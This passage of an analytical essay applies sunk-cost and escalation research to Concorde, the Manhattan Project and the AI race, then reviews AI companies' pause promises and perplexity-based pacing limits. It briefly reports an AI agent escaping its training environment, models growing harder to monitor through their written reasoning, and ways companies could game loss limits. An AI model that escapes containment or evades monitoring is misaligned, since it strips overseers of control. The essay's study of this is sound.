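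The clearest test comes from a change in the risks leaders face if they give up. In October 1998, British police arrested the former Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet in London, the first time a foreign state had arrested a former leader for international crimes. Daniel Krcmaric treats the arrest as a sudden warning to other leaders responsible for atrocities that exile was no longer safe. Before 1998, this culpability made no difference to whether leaders went into exile or to how long civil wars lasted. Afterwards, culpable leaders were less likely to flee, and the civil wars under them lasted longer. The arrest made giving up more dangerous for these leaders but didn't change what they had already put into the wars, so sunk costs can't explain the change. Other things also happened around 1998, such as the agreement to create the International Criminal Court, but most of them also made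 exile less safe.

*War outcomes and leader tenure*, which Croco wrote with Jessica Weeks, finds that the result of a war affects how long leaders stay in power only if they are both culpable and easy to remove. A secure dictator can lose a war and stay in power, so he has less reason to gamble, but also less reason to avoid a bad war.

### Concorde

The sunk-cost fallacy is also called the Concorde fallacy, but Britain also had diplomatic reasons for building the aircraft. Britain and France signed the Concorde treaty in November 1962. Its first article, reproduced in Heritage Concorde's *1962 Concorde Treaty*, committed them to share the work, spending and proceeds equally. *The Road to Concorde* (2002) calls the agreement irreversible and traces it to Britain's weak position in 1961. The Americans had declined to build a supersonic airliner with Britain, and Britain had decided to apply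 to join the European Common Market. The aircraft was therefore partly a way to show France that Britain was a reliable European partner.

Harold Wilson's Labour government took office in October 1964 and inherited a large balance-of-payments deficit. It had not signed the Concorde treaty and had no reason to defend it. According to *A treaty too far* (Johnman and Lynch, 2002), the government tried to cancel several expensive prestige projects, including Concorde, then discovered that the Concorde agreement had the full force of an international treaty rather than a commercial contract. According to Hansard (1964), the official record of Parliament, by mid-November ministers had only asked France for an urgent review and were considering the reply from Georges Pompidou, the French prime minister.

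The Concorde treaty set no penalties for leaving, although popular accounts often say it set heavy ones. Roy Jenkins, the aviation minister, told the Commons that it required no payment if one side ended it, although each government would owe its own contractors whatever their contracts specified (Hansard, 1964). The government worried instead that it had no lawful way to leave. If Britain simply walked out, France could take it to the International Court of Justice and claim damages that nobody could predict.

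Suppose finishing the aircraft would cost another 400 and bring in 100. If the two countries split this equally, each expects to lose 150 by continuing. If a court would make a country that left on its own pay its partner 200, leaving would be worse than staying. Together the countries would save 300 by stopping, but only if both agreed, and then neither would owe the other anything. The investors bound by pay-to-play terms were in the same position. Historians of the project, including Johnman and Lynch, have concluded that cancelling would have cost Britain more than continuing.

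France's attitude was therefore decisive, and France wanted the aircraft. Lynch and Johnman's *Technological Non-Co-operation* describes Concorde as a rare joint attempt "to challenge American hegemony in a field of advanced technology". The French government valued this however many aircraft the airlines bought. British ministers foresaw that Concorde would be a commercial disaster and seriously considered withdrawing several times in the 1960s, but they stayed each time.

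They also passed up chances to make leaving easier. In April 1970 a Labour MP asked whether the government would seek a clause allowing either side to leave at three months' notice. The minister answered only "No" (Hansard, *Anglo-French Concorde Agreement*). On 22 January 1973 another minister confirmed that there was still no break clause (Hansard, 1973). Nine days later the American airlines Pan Am and TWA dropped their options to buy the aircraft. Parliament could not easily judge what Britain still owed, because the responsible minister had exchanged letters with his French counterpart in 1968 that the government was still keeping confidential in July 1974 (Hansard, 1974).

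That same month Wilson, back in office, agreed with the French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, to build only sixteen aircraft for service. Commercial flights began in 1976, three years late. History of Government's *Concorde's first British test flight 50 years on* (2019) puts the cost at over £1.3 billion, against an original estimate of £70 million, though British prices roughly tripled in between. The only buyers were British Airways and Air France, which the two governments owned.

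Parts of this story don't fit the usual meaning of the Concorde fallacy. The ministers who most wanted to stop the project were newcomers, like the new bank managers who write off their predecessors' loans, but the treaty prevented them. The Conservatives who returned to power in 1970 had signed the treaty, so they had a past decision to justify. But they also wanted to join the Common Market and needed French goodwill, and continuing would help them keep it regardless of what the aircraft earned.

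Airbus is a useful comparison with Concorde because it involved the same British government and the same French partner. Britain left Airbus in 1969, when the governments had committed only to an early design stage. *Perfidious Albion* describes the resulting bad feeling in Paris and accusations that Britain was an untrustworthy partner. A government unable to accept a sunk cost or offend France would have stayed in both projects. The comparison isn't conclusive, because Airbus had absorbed far less money by then. Airbus also went on to succeed, so leaving early is not always wise.

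### The Manhattan Project after the German threat had gone

The Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs, began out of fear that Germany would build one first. In November 1944, an Allied intelligence mission called Alsos, whose chief scientist was the physicist Samuel Goudsmit, found papers in Strasbourg showing that German scientists were far from building a bomb. The project continued even though its original reason had disappeared.

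Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to the Los Alamos laboratory with the British team, is the only scientist known to have left because of this. He left at the end of 1944. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he described the reasons colleagues gave for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether their calculations were right, and these colleagues thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others expected the bomb to save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers. Robert Wilson, who led the laboratory's research division, organised a meeting there about what the bomb would mean for the world, and later regretted that he hadn't stopped to reconsider when Germany surrendered.

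None of the reasons Rotblat lists is strictly a sunk cost. Curiosity about a nearly finished experiment comes closest. The years spent looking for an answer don't change its value, but people find it harder to stop when they are close to the end.

Two questions help separate sunk costs from new goals. The first is whether the goals that remained justified the remaining cost. By March 1945 the project had spent nearly $2 billion, most of its total cost. Suppose finishing would take another $500 million. The United States was spending around $7 billion a month on the war, so a one in four chance of shortening it by two weeks would be worth about $800 million in money alone. On that calculation, someone with no past decisions to defend would also have finished the bomb. The calculation leaves out the people the bomb would kill, which was Rotblat's whole objection.

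It also matters when the goals appeared, because a goal adopted only after the old one fails may be an excuse for carrying on. But the committee that supervised the project had discussed dropping the first bomb on the Japanese fleet at Truk, in the Pacific, as early as May 1943. Rotblat also remembered hearing General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, though he was writing four decades later. So Japan and perhaps the Soviet Union were old goals for the project's managers but new ones for scientists who had joined to stop Hitler. Those scientists must have been strongly tempted to accept the new goals without much thought.

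Sunk costs show up more plainly in what officials wrote about money. James Byrnes, who directed the wartime economy, warned President Roosevelt in March 1945 that if the project failed it would face "relentless investigation and criticism". He sensibly proposed an outside review by scientists. William Leahy, the president's chief of staff, who thought the bomb's use was wrong, wrote in his memoirs that scientists and others had wanted to go ahead partly because of the vast sums already spent. His account deserves some caution because he was explaining his opponents' motives after the event. Byrnes's warning is better evidence, and it describes a leader's fear of blame, as in the wars that Croco studied.

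### What the American and Chinese governments say they want

Advocates of an American effort to build superintelligence have taken the Manhattan Project as their model. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. The White House's AI plan of July 2025 is titled *Winning the Race* and commits the country to achieving and keeping unchallenged technological dominance.

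Chinese official documents describe a different goal. The government's 2017 AI plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 mostly concerns adoption and calls for AI agents and devices to reach 90 per cent of users in the economy by 2030. Chinese leaders also stress self-reliance in chips and software. At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang warned against reckless competition between countries over AI.

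Official statements are poor evidence of private intentions, and a government that expected a decisive military advantage from AI would have good reason to talk about factories and hospitals. But if the two governments do want what they say, the race is less like a dollar auction than it looks. Chinese industry would still benefit from using AI widely even if an American company had a better model, so China would lose only part of the prize by coming second. The race models discussed earlier predict less waste when losing does less harm.

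The American goal of keeping a lead over China is harder to reach and to give up, because it has no end point. The Manhattan Project's first aim had a clear end, so Rotblat could tell when it was over. The United States can treat signs that China is catching up as a reason to spend more, and it can do the same with signs that its spending has worked.

### Does the race defeat its own aims?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept, for the sake of argument, the two assumptions that the case for racing needs. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, large enough to defeat a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. The second is that states understand this and care above all about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman derive three dangers from these assumptions.

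The first risk is war. If an American project would end China's ability to defend itself, China has good reason to attack the project before it succeeds, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons against data centres, hoping to keep the fight limited. An attack could be avoided only if China didn't see the importance of superintelligence, if the United States could keep the project secret, or if China thought it could win the race, in which case an American victory would be far from certain. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

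The second danger is loss of control. Only a very fast improvement would bring a decisive advantage, because a slow one would give rivals time to catch up. But developers are least likely to understand what they have built when it improves that fast. The third danger is that a government or company in control of such a system could also dominate its own country, which would end the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

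Katzke and Futerman conclude that the AI race is a trust dilemma. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, each state prefers mutual restraint to every other outcome and races only if it expects the other to race.

Which of these is right depends on how dangerous the three barriers are. As an illustration, suppose complete victory is worth 10 to a state, mutual restraint is worth 6, and losing the race or failing at any barrier is worth 0. A state racing alone has to get past all three barriers, and if both race, each is equally likely to come first.

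| What the two states do | Value if each barrier is passed with 80% probability | Value if it is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 | 6 |
| This state races alone | 5.1 | 7.3 |
| Both race | 2.6 each | 3.6 each |
| This state holds back alone | 0 | 0 |

If the chance of controlling the technology is 80 per cent, racing alone is worth less than mutual restraint, so the race is a trust dilemma, as Katzke and Futerman argue. Above about 84 per cent, for example at 90 per cent, racing alone is worth more, and the race becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Two people who agree about the logic can therefore reach opposite conclusions because one is slightly more optimistic about control.

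Even in the trust dilemma, with the 80 per cent figures, a state should hold back only if it is at least 74 per cent sure that the other will too. Katzke and Futerman propose building that confidence through verification, meaning inspections and other checks that an agreement is being kept. They are optimistic because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy.

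This expectation now looks doubtful. Companies train the strongest models in the same kind of data centres that serve their paying customers, so an inspector would have to distinguish a forbidden training run from the ordinary commercial work next to it.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang rely less on trust. They expect states to deter each other by threatening to sabotage any rival project that seems about to succeed. That would also stop a race, but through the attacks that Katzke and Futerman want to avoid.

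### The case for staying ahead

The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both argued that democracies should be the first to build powerful AI. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to bring an advantage comparable to nuclear weapons, and thinks whoever has it will dominate those who don't. Amodei proposed in 2024 that a coalition of democracies use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and then share the benefits with countries that join it. If holding back would let another government win and rule badly, restraint is safe only when everyone keeps to it.

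Their best argument is about safety. A country that is far ahead can slow down and fix problems without losing its lead, as in the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, while one that is level with its rival would fall behind if it did. This argument is about the future and doesn't depend on sunk costs.

The argument depends on the leader using the lead to slow down. A leader who tries to protect every month of advantage will never slow down, and the rival will keep racing because the leader does. Advocates could answer this by saying how large a lead they would need before slowing down, and what they would do with the time. Without such a figure, they can make the same case for one more year of racing every year, just as a bidder in an auction can keep making the same case for one more bid.

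*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also questions how large the prize is and whether the winner could completely dominate the losers. It argues that cooperation, perhaps with some careful deterrence, would bring most of the benefits at much lower risk. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* argues that self-interest alone could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman argue that a country can seek a general technological lead over its rivals without trying to build superintelligence, a distinction both camps could accept. In late 2024 they thought this was still the dominant view in American politics.

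### Playing the race out

Some researchers study the AI race by having people act it out, since it can't be rerun. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports on Intelligence Rising, a game first developed in 2018 in which teams play governments and AI companies and make decisions over several simulated years. An interviewer experienced in drawing out expert judgement questioned the game's three senior facilitators, who had together watched 43 games over about four years.

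The facilitators repeatedly saw races make the simulated world less stable. Players often reached international agreements, but these often proved fragile. Sudden crises and thefts of AI models through weak computer security changed the course of many games. Company and government teams regularly wanted different things, which resembles the gap between those who make decisions and those who bear the consequences.

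These are three people's impressions, not counts of what happened in each game. The facilitators designed the exercise partly to make players aware of catastrophic risks, so they may have noticed games with disasters more readily than games without them. Each game lasts an afternoon, and the players answer to no voters, have no money at stake and know the game is about dangerous AI.

The design also leaves out the comparison that matters most for escalation, between individuals and teams. If one person played each state in some games and a team did in others, with identical events, the organisers could see which found it easier to leave the race. They could also vary how much each side had spent before the game began and keep everything else the same. Forty-three games are probably too few for that, since each game produces only one ending.

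### A way to stop

The agreements that governments and companies made in autumn 2026 are a small test of whether states are preparing to stop if they have to. On 29 September, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Arnold & Porter (2026) explain in *What's In A Name?* that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general, not just the most powerful systems. Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies would set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, with minimum standards for internal controls to follow by the end of January.

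These commitments have dates, so it is possible to check whether the companies keep them. As Reuters describes them, however, they don't specify any audit finding that would require a company to stop training a model, and they don't limit the government itself.

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November. The United States and China did not. According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026), the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents. The call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk.

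Wilson's ministers wanted to stop Concorde, but a treaty committed them to it. No treaty obliges the United States or China to build superintelligence, so either could change course without breaking its word to the other. The Concorde partners, however, shared the costs of a joint project, and in 1974 they were able to agree to stop at sixteen aircraft. The United States and China have not agreed on a point at which both would stop, and neither can reliably tell whether the other has stopped.

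## Ways to make stopping easier

The United States and China have not agreed on a point at which to stop, but a company or project team can set one for itself. Researchers have proposed several ways to do that, or to make the decision to stop easier when bad news comes. They tested most of these methods on projects without a rival.

### Limits set in advance

People who set a limit before the bad news arrives have less to justify. In the machine example, finishing costs $6 million, and the machine brings in $14 million if it does well and $2 million if it doesn't. If p is the chance that it does well, finishing pays only when

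14p + 2(1 − p) > 6, which gives p > 1/3.

The company could agree on that figure before asking anybody for a new estimate, and stop if the answer is lower.

Simonson and Staw (1992) found in *Deescalation Strategies* that people escalated less when they had to set a minimum target beforehand and knew that missing it would mean a change of policy. People also escalated less when they were judged on how they made the decision instead of how it turned out.

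A limit on total spending is easier to write down but works less well. Suppose the company had capped the project at $9 million. After it has spent $8 million, finishing needs another $2 million and should bring in $5 million, but that would exceed the cap. Heath (1995) found in *Escalation and De-escalation of Commitment in Response to Sunk Costs* that people do quit when they have used up a budget, even if continuing would be profitable. A spending cap therefore still bases the decision on past spending, and can end a project too early.

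The person who sets a limit on a project can usually change it, or can avoid finding out that the project has reached it, as the bank lenders did when they refused to downgrade struggling borrowers. A limit works better when it is harder to change, so it helps if somebody else has to agree to the change.

### A different person for the second decision

New managers at banks and new chief executives after takeovers were less attached to earlier investments than the people they replaced. But a new person may take on their predecessor's need to justify the first decision.

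Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky (2009), in *Vicarious Entrapment*, tested this with three experiments in which every participant inherited a bad decision. In the first, 55 students read Staw's case and learned that an earlier participant, "BG", had put $5 million into the division that then did worse. The students then divided another $10 million. Those who had imagined BG's thoughts and feelings gave his division 0.58 standard deviations more than those told to stay objective.

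In the second, 54 students wrote about a day in the life of a hiring manager, some of them from his perspective, and then took over his job. Those who had taken his perspective gave a more generous package of pay and holidays to a poorly performing employee he had hired. The third used 33 economics students, who knew that sunk costs shouldn't matter. Some first wrote about working with other people and some about working alone. Those who wrote about working with others put more into the failing division, by 0.96 standard deviations, and also felt worse about themselves when they heard the results of a choice they hadn't made.

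These samples are very small. Even if the true effects were as large as reported, three experiments of this size would all detect them only about a quarter of the time, so the real effects are probably smaller. No participant had made the first decision, so we also can't tell how much of the benefit of a new decider was lost.

The result still matters for choosing a successor. Gunia and colleagues recommend true outsiders, because a deputy from the same department has usually worked with the old decider for years. But an outsider knows less about the project and may drop it even if it is good.

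### Dissent and if-then plans

Organisations often try to avoid bad group decisions by asking one member to argue against the plan. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment in group decision making*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) found that real disagreement protected better against escalation. A likely reason is that members can discount objections from someone assigned to object, and may even feel safer for having heard them. A member who preferred the other option from the start has no earlier support for the plan to defend and won't drop the argument when the meeting ends.

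A manager can't order people to disagree, but can choose members who already do and ask for their opinions in writing before the discussion. The Nottingham groups fined members who held back from a contest. If colleagues in a company punish dissenters in a similar way, the dissenters may leave or fall silent, leaving the group with only assigned critics.

An if-then plan links a situation to a response in advance, so people don't have to work out what to do under pressure. Wieber, Thürmer and Gollwitzer (2015), in *Attenuating the Escalation of Commitment to a Faltering Project in Decision-Making Groups*, had groups plan to take the view of a neutral observer whenever they made an investment decision. These groups escalated less after bad news than groups that had only the goal of deciding well. Gunia and colleagues gave nearly the opposite instruction, telling their students to take the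 view of the person who had made the mistake.

The plan depends on members noticing that its "if" condition has been met. "If we are about to vote on the next payment" is easy to recognise, but with "if the project is failing", the group would have to argue about whether it is, which members would prefer not to see.

### Reports that leave out the past

Reports to a committee could leave out past spending, which can't influence members who never see it, and show only what finishing will cost, what it should bring in, and what else the money could do. Northcraft and Neale (1986) found in *Opportunity Costs and the Framing of Resource Allocation Decisions* that people were less inclined to continue a failing course when they were shown other uses for the money.

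Such a report is only as reliable as its forecast, and the people who run the project often write that forecast. In the machine example, raising the estimated chance of success from 25 to 35 per cent turns an expected loss into an expected gain, and nobody could prove the higher figure wrong.

Leaving the past out of a report also hides how accurate earlier forecasts were. Suppose the engineers report every year that the machine needs another $4 million and will bring in $5 million. The committee should approve it each year on those figures, but after three years it has spent $12 million and still has no machine. The $12 million is sunk, but the three wrong forecasts are evidence about the fourth. A better report would leave out the money already spent and include what the same people predicted last time.

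### Why a private limit isn't enough in a contest

A limit can stop a company from spending more on a failing project, but in a contest, a rival who knows the limit also knows how long to wait. In a simple war of attrition, two sides each pay 1 per period until one quits and the other wins a prize of 100. If one side announces that it will quit after 40 periods and the other believes it, the other will wait, pay 40 and win 100. The first side would lose 40, so it should quit immediately. If it instead announced a limit of 110 periods and the rival believed it, the rival would lose money by waiting and should quit immediately. In this example, a limit makes the rival quit only if it is high enough to let the company spend more than the prize is worth.

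Keeping the limit secret avoids this, but then the rival has no reason to stop sooner. A secret limit therefore only keeps its owner from spending more than planned.

A simple game shows what would help. Suppose two companies can each stop or go on, and going on costs 30 in money and risk. If both go on, they are equally likely to win, and if both stop, they share the market equally. In the first column of figures, the winner gets the whole prize of 100, and in the second, the loser gets 40.

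| What the companies do | Winner gets 100 | Winner gets 60, loser 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 50 each | 50 each |
| Both go on | 20 each | 20 each |
| This company stops alone | 0 | 40 |
| This company goes on alone | 70 | 30 |

When the winner takes everything, each company does better by going on, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both stopped. In this game, reducing the winner's share to anything below 80, such as 60, makes stopping the better choice for each company, whatever the other does.

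Even if the prize stays the same size, stopping can be easier if the rival can see a company stop and may then follow. Stopping first yields 50 if the rival follows and 0 if it doesn't, while going on yields 20. Stopping first is therefore better on average if the chance that the rival follows is above 40 per cent. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each side must also find out quickly whether the other has stopped.

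### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. AGORA, an online collection of AI policy documents, reproduces the clause.

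Unlike a private limit, this rule doesn't fail when a rival continues, because the rival's progress triggers it. It also makes losing less painful if the company that assists shares in the result. But OpenAI alone would judge whether the rival was safe enough and close enough, and companies rarely think highly of their nearest competitor's safety work.

Whether the clause applies also depends on what "success" means. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that somebody will build AGI within two years, and three companies are equally likely to be first. If success means being first, each has a 30 per cent chance, and the clause does not apply. Close races like this are also the most dangerous in the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. If success just means building AGI, all three companies could pass the test at once, and each would have to assist the others.

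In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). Euronews (2026) compared the new principles with OpenAI's charter and found that they don't mention stepping aside. Altman wrote instead that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. That could lead to a joint pause, which the charter didn't offer. But the principles don't specify what would trigger this collaboration, so outsiders couldn't tell if OpenAI had failed to follow through.

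### Promises to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, was a company-wide if-then plan. It sorted models into safety levels by what they could do, and each higher level required stronger safeguards. According to PC Gamer, the policy said that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fell behind. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, describes the promise to pause as covering both development and deployment.

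OpenAI's equivalent, the Preparedness Framework, appeared that December. It ruled out further development of any model whose risk remained "critical" after safeguards.

Both companies have since loosened their promises. In April 2025, OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI said so publicly and stayed more careful than that developer. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the group of employees that security at its third safety level had to protect against. The change may have been reasonable, but Anthropic made it about a week before it first applied that level.

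The larger revision came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. Semafor reported that the company had replaced a binary trigger with more flexible responses, and that an executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

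The new policy lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it will not promise to follow alone. An appendix adds commitments that apply when Anthropic can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same.

In terms of the game above, Anthropic replaced a promise to stop alone with a promise to stop if the others do. That makes sense if the winner takes nearly everything. But if every company waits until it is confident that the others will stop, they can all continue indefinitely without breaking a promise. For conditional promises to work, one company has to stop first, or an outsider has to be able to tell all of them when the condition is met.

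Competition was only one reason for the change. Anthropic (2026) also reported that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a longer laboratory trial, but by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, but it found the evidence too weak to persuade other companies or governments. The vague "if" was therefore a problem even for a company that was looking for the trigger in good faith.

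One of the new thresholds, for AI that speeds up AI research, is more precise. Anthropic will treat it as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if progress, plausibly because of automation, reaches double the fastest rate sustained without much help from AI. The company decides for itself whether the threshold has been crossed, although the policy requires at least one outside reviewer at that stage.

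Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think the revision broke its commitments, and that some now think no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. Anthropic replies that it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, and that being open about the problem was better. This argument is based on future consequences, not money already spent. But Staw's theory predicts that people who have invested a lot will find such arguments easy to believe, and the people who made the decision had invested years in the company. An outside body with the power to refuse the change would have been a better judge of the argument than Anthropic's own leaders.

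### Shared limits

OpenAI's leaders have since proposed limits that would apply to everyone. On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes the proposal's two principles: the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a company should have to show it has enough safeguards before passing each limit.

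Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that cautious companies are not left behind. They wrote that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped its closed training environment, and that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". A company can therefore stop alone for a while, but doing so puts it at a disadvantage.

Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability pᵢ to the i-th word that actually comes next in a text of N words, then

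loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)/N, and perplexity = e^loss.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the week before that companies agree not to go below a certain perplexity score until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a specific milestone. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a better model has a lower score. A model that gives every correct word (in practice, every piece of a word) a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. Researchers measure perplexity after pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns from large amounts of text.

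That condition may be hard to meet. One of OpenAI's main ways of monitoring its models is to read the reasoning they write out before answering. In September, Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that the company's ability to rely on this was "progressively diminishing", partly because models were getting better without written reasoning. If the companies can't reach the milestone, they will have to stay where they are for a long time or choose an easier one, which is how limits on failing projects usually break down.

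As Constantin points out, the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the limit. If no one is checking, a rival that continues will probably be discovered late, if at all.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), published by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, examines a simple version in which companies train no model with a lower perplexity for several months. It identifies two serious weaknesses. The first is that companies can cheat. A capable model that never uses the letter Z would give zero probability to any text containing one, so its perplexity would be infinite and no limit would stop it. Auditors would catch that trick, but subtler ones might be hard to tell from honest changes in method.

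The second weakness is that research would continue under the limit, and companies would build up unused improvements. Suppose each month of research still yields half a month's progress. A company that breaks the limit after a year can quickly jump six months ahead, or twelve months ahead after two years. The reward for leaving the agreement therefore grows over time, and the stored ideas could also leak. Larsen and colleagues would like the agreement to restrict this research too. They still support the limit as it stands, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance, because a delay gives people more time to prepare even if progress later catches up.

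### Kaplan's reply on measurement

Anthropic's chief science officer answered on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss figures, welcomed the idea and offered to work on shared measures. This is a small matching move of the kind the game calls for, although it matches the sharing of information, not a stop. Kaplan then listed three drawbacks of using loss as a limit.

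Loss misses the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn from feedback to solve problems and write code. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives his examples from older OpenAI models:

| Comparison | Loss after pretraining | Overall capability scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | Almost the same | 127 and 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | Lower for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |

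A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable.

Kaplan's second objection is that a company could, at almost no cost, change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. His third is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to give models goals that people didn't intend. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. Lorica (2026) adds in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that the share of development work done by AI deserves at least as much attention as the usual measures of performance.

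So Kaplan wants to track three more things: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are more closely related to the danger than loss is, but they are harder for outsiders to check. Loss is one number computed on a fixed set of texts, whereas measuring AI's effect on research requires a company's internal records.

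METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, recently studied how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. METR could state its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could speed up other developers, which is a reasonable concern because that could make the race faster. But rivals who can't see the evidence have to trust METR's judgement before they match a stop.

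In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk teams. If the same evaluators worked inside every company, they could confirm that a rival had stopped without revealing how its models worked. The plan covers only Anthropic, and Anthropic can end it.

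Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require such evaluators. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists what Amodei wants in legislation, including risk assessments, audits, evaluators with access like an employee's, and a speed limit to prevent AI from improving itself without people in control. Under such a law, a company could not decide on its own to loosen its limits, and American rivals that preferred to continue would be bound too. Companies in China would not be. Amodei argues that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and can slow China in other ways, such as restricting its access to chips. That argument holds only while the United States keeps its lead, so a law that relied on it would also need to specify what happens when the lead shrinks.
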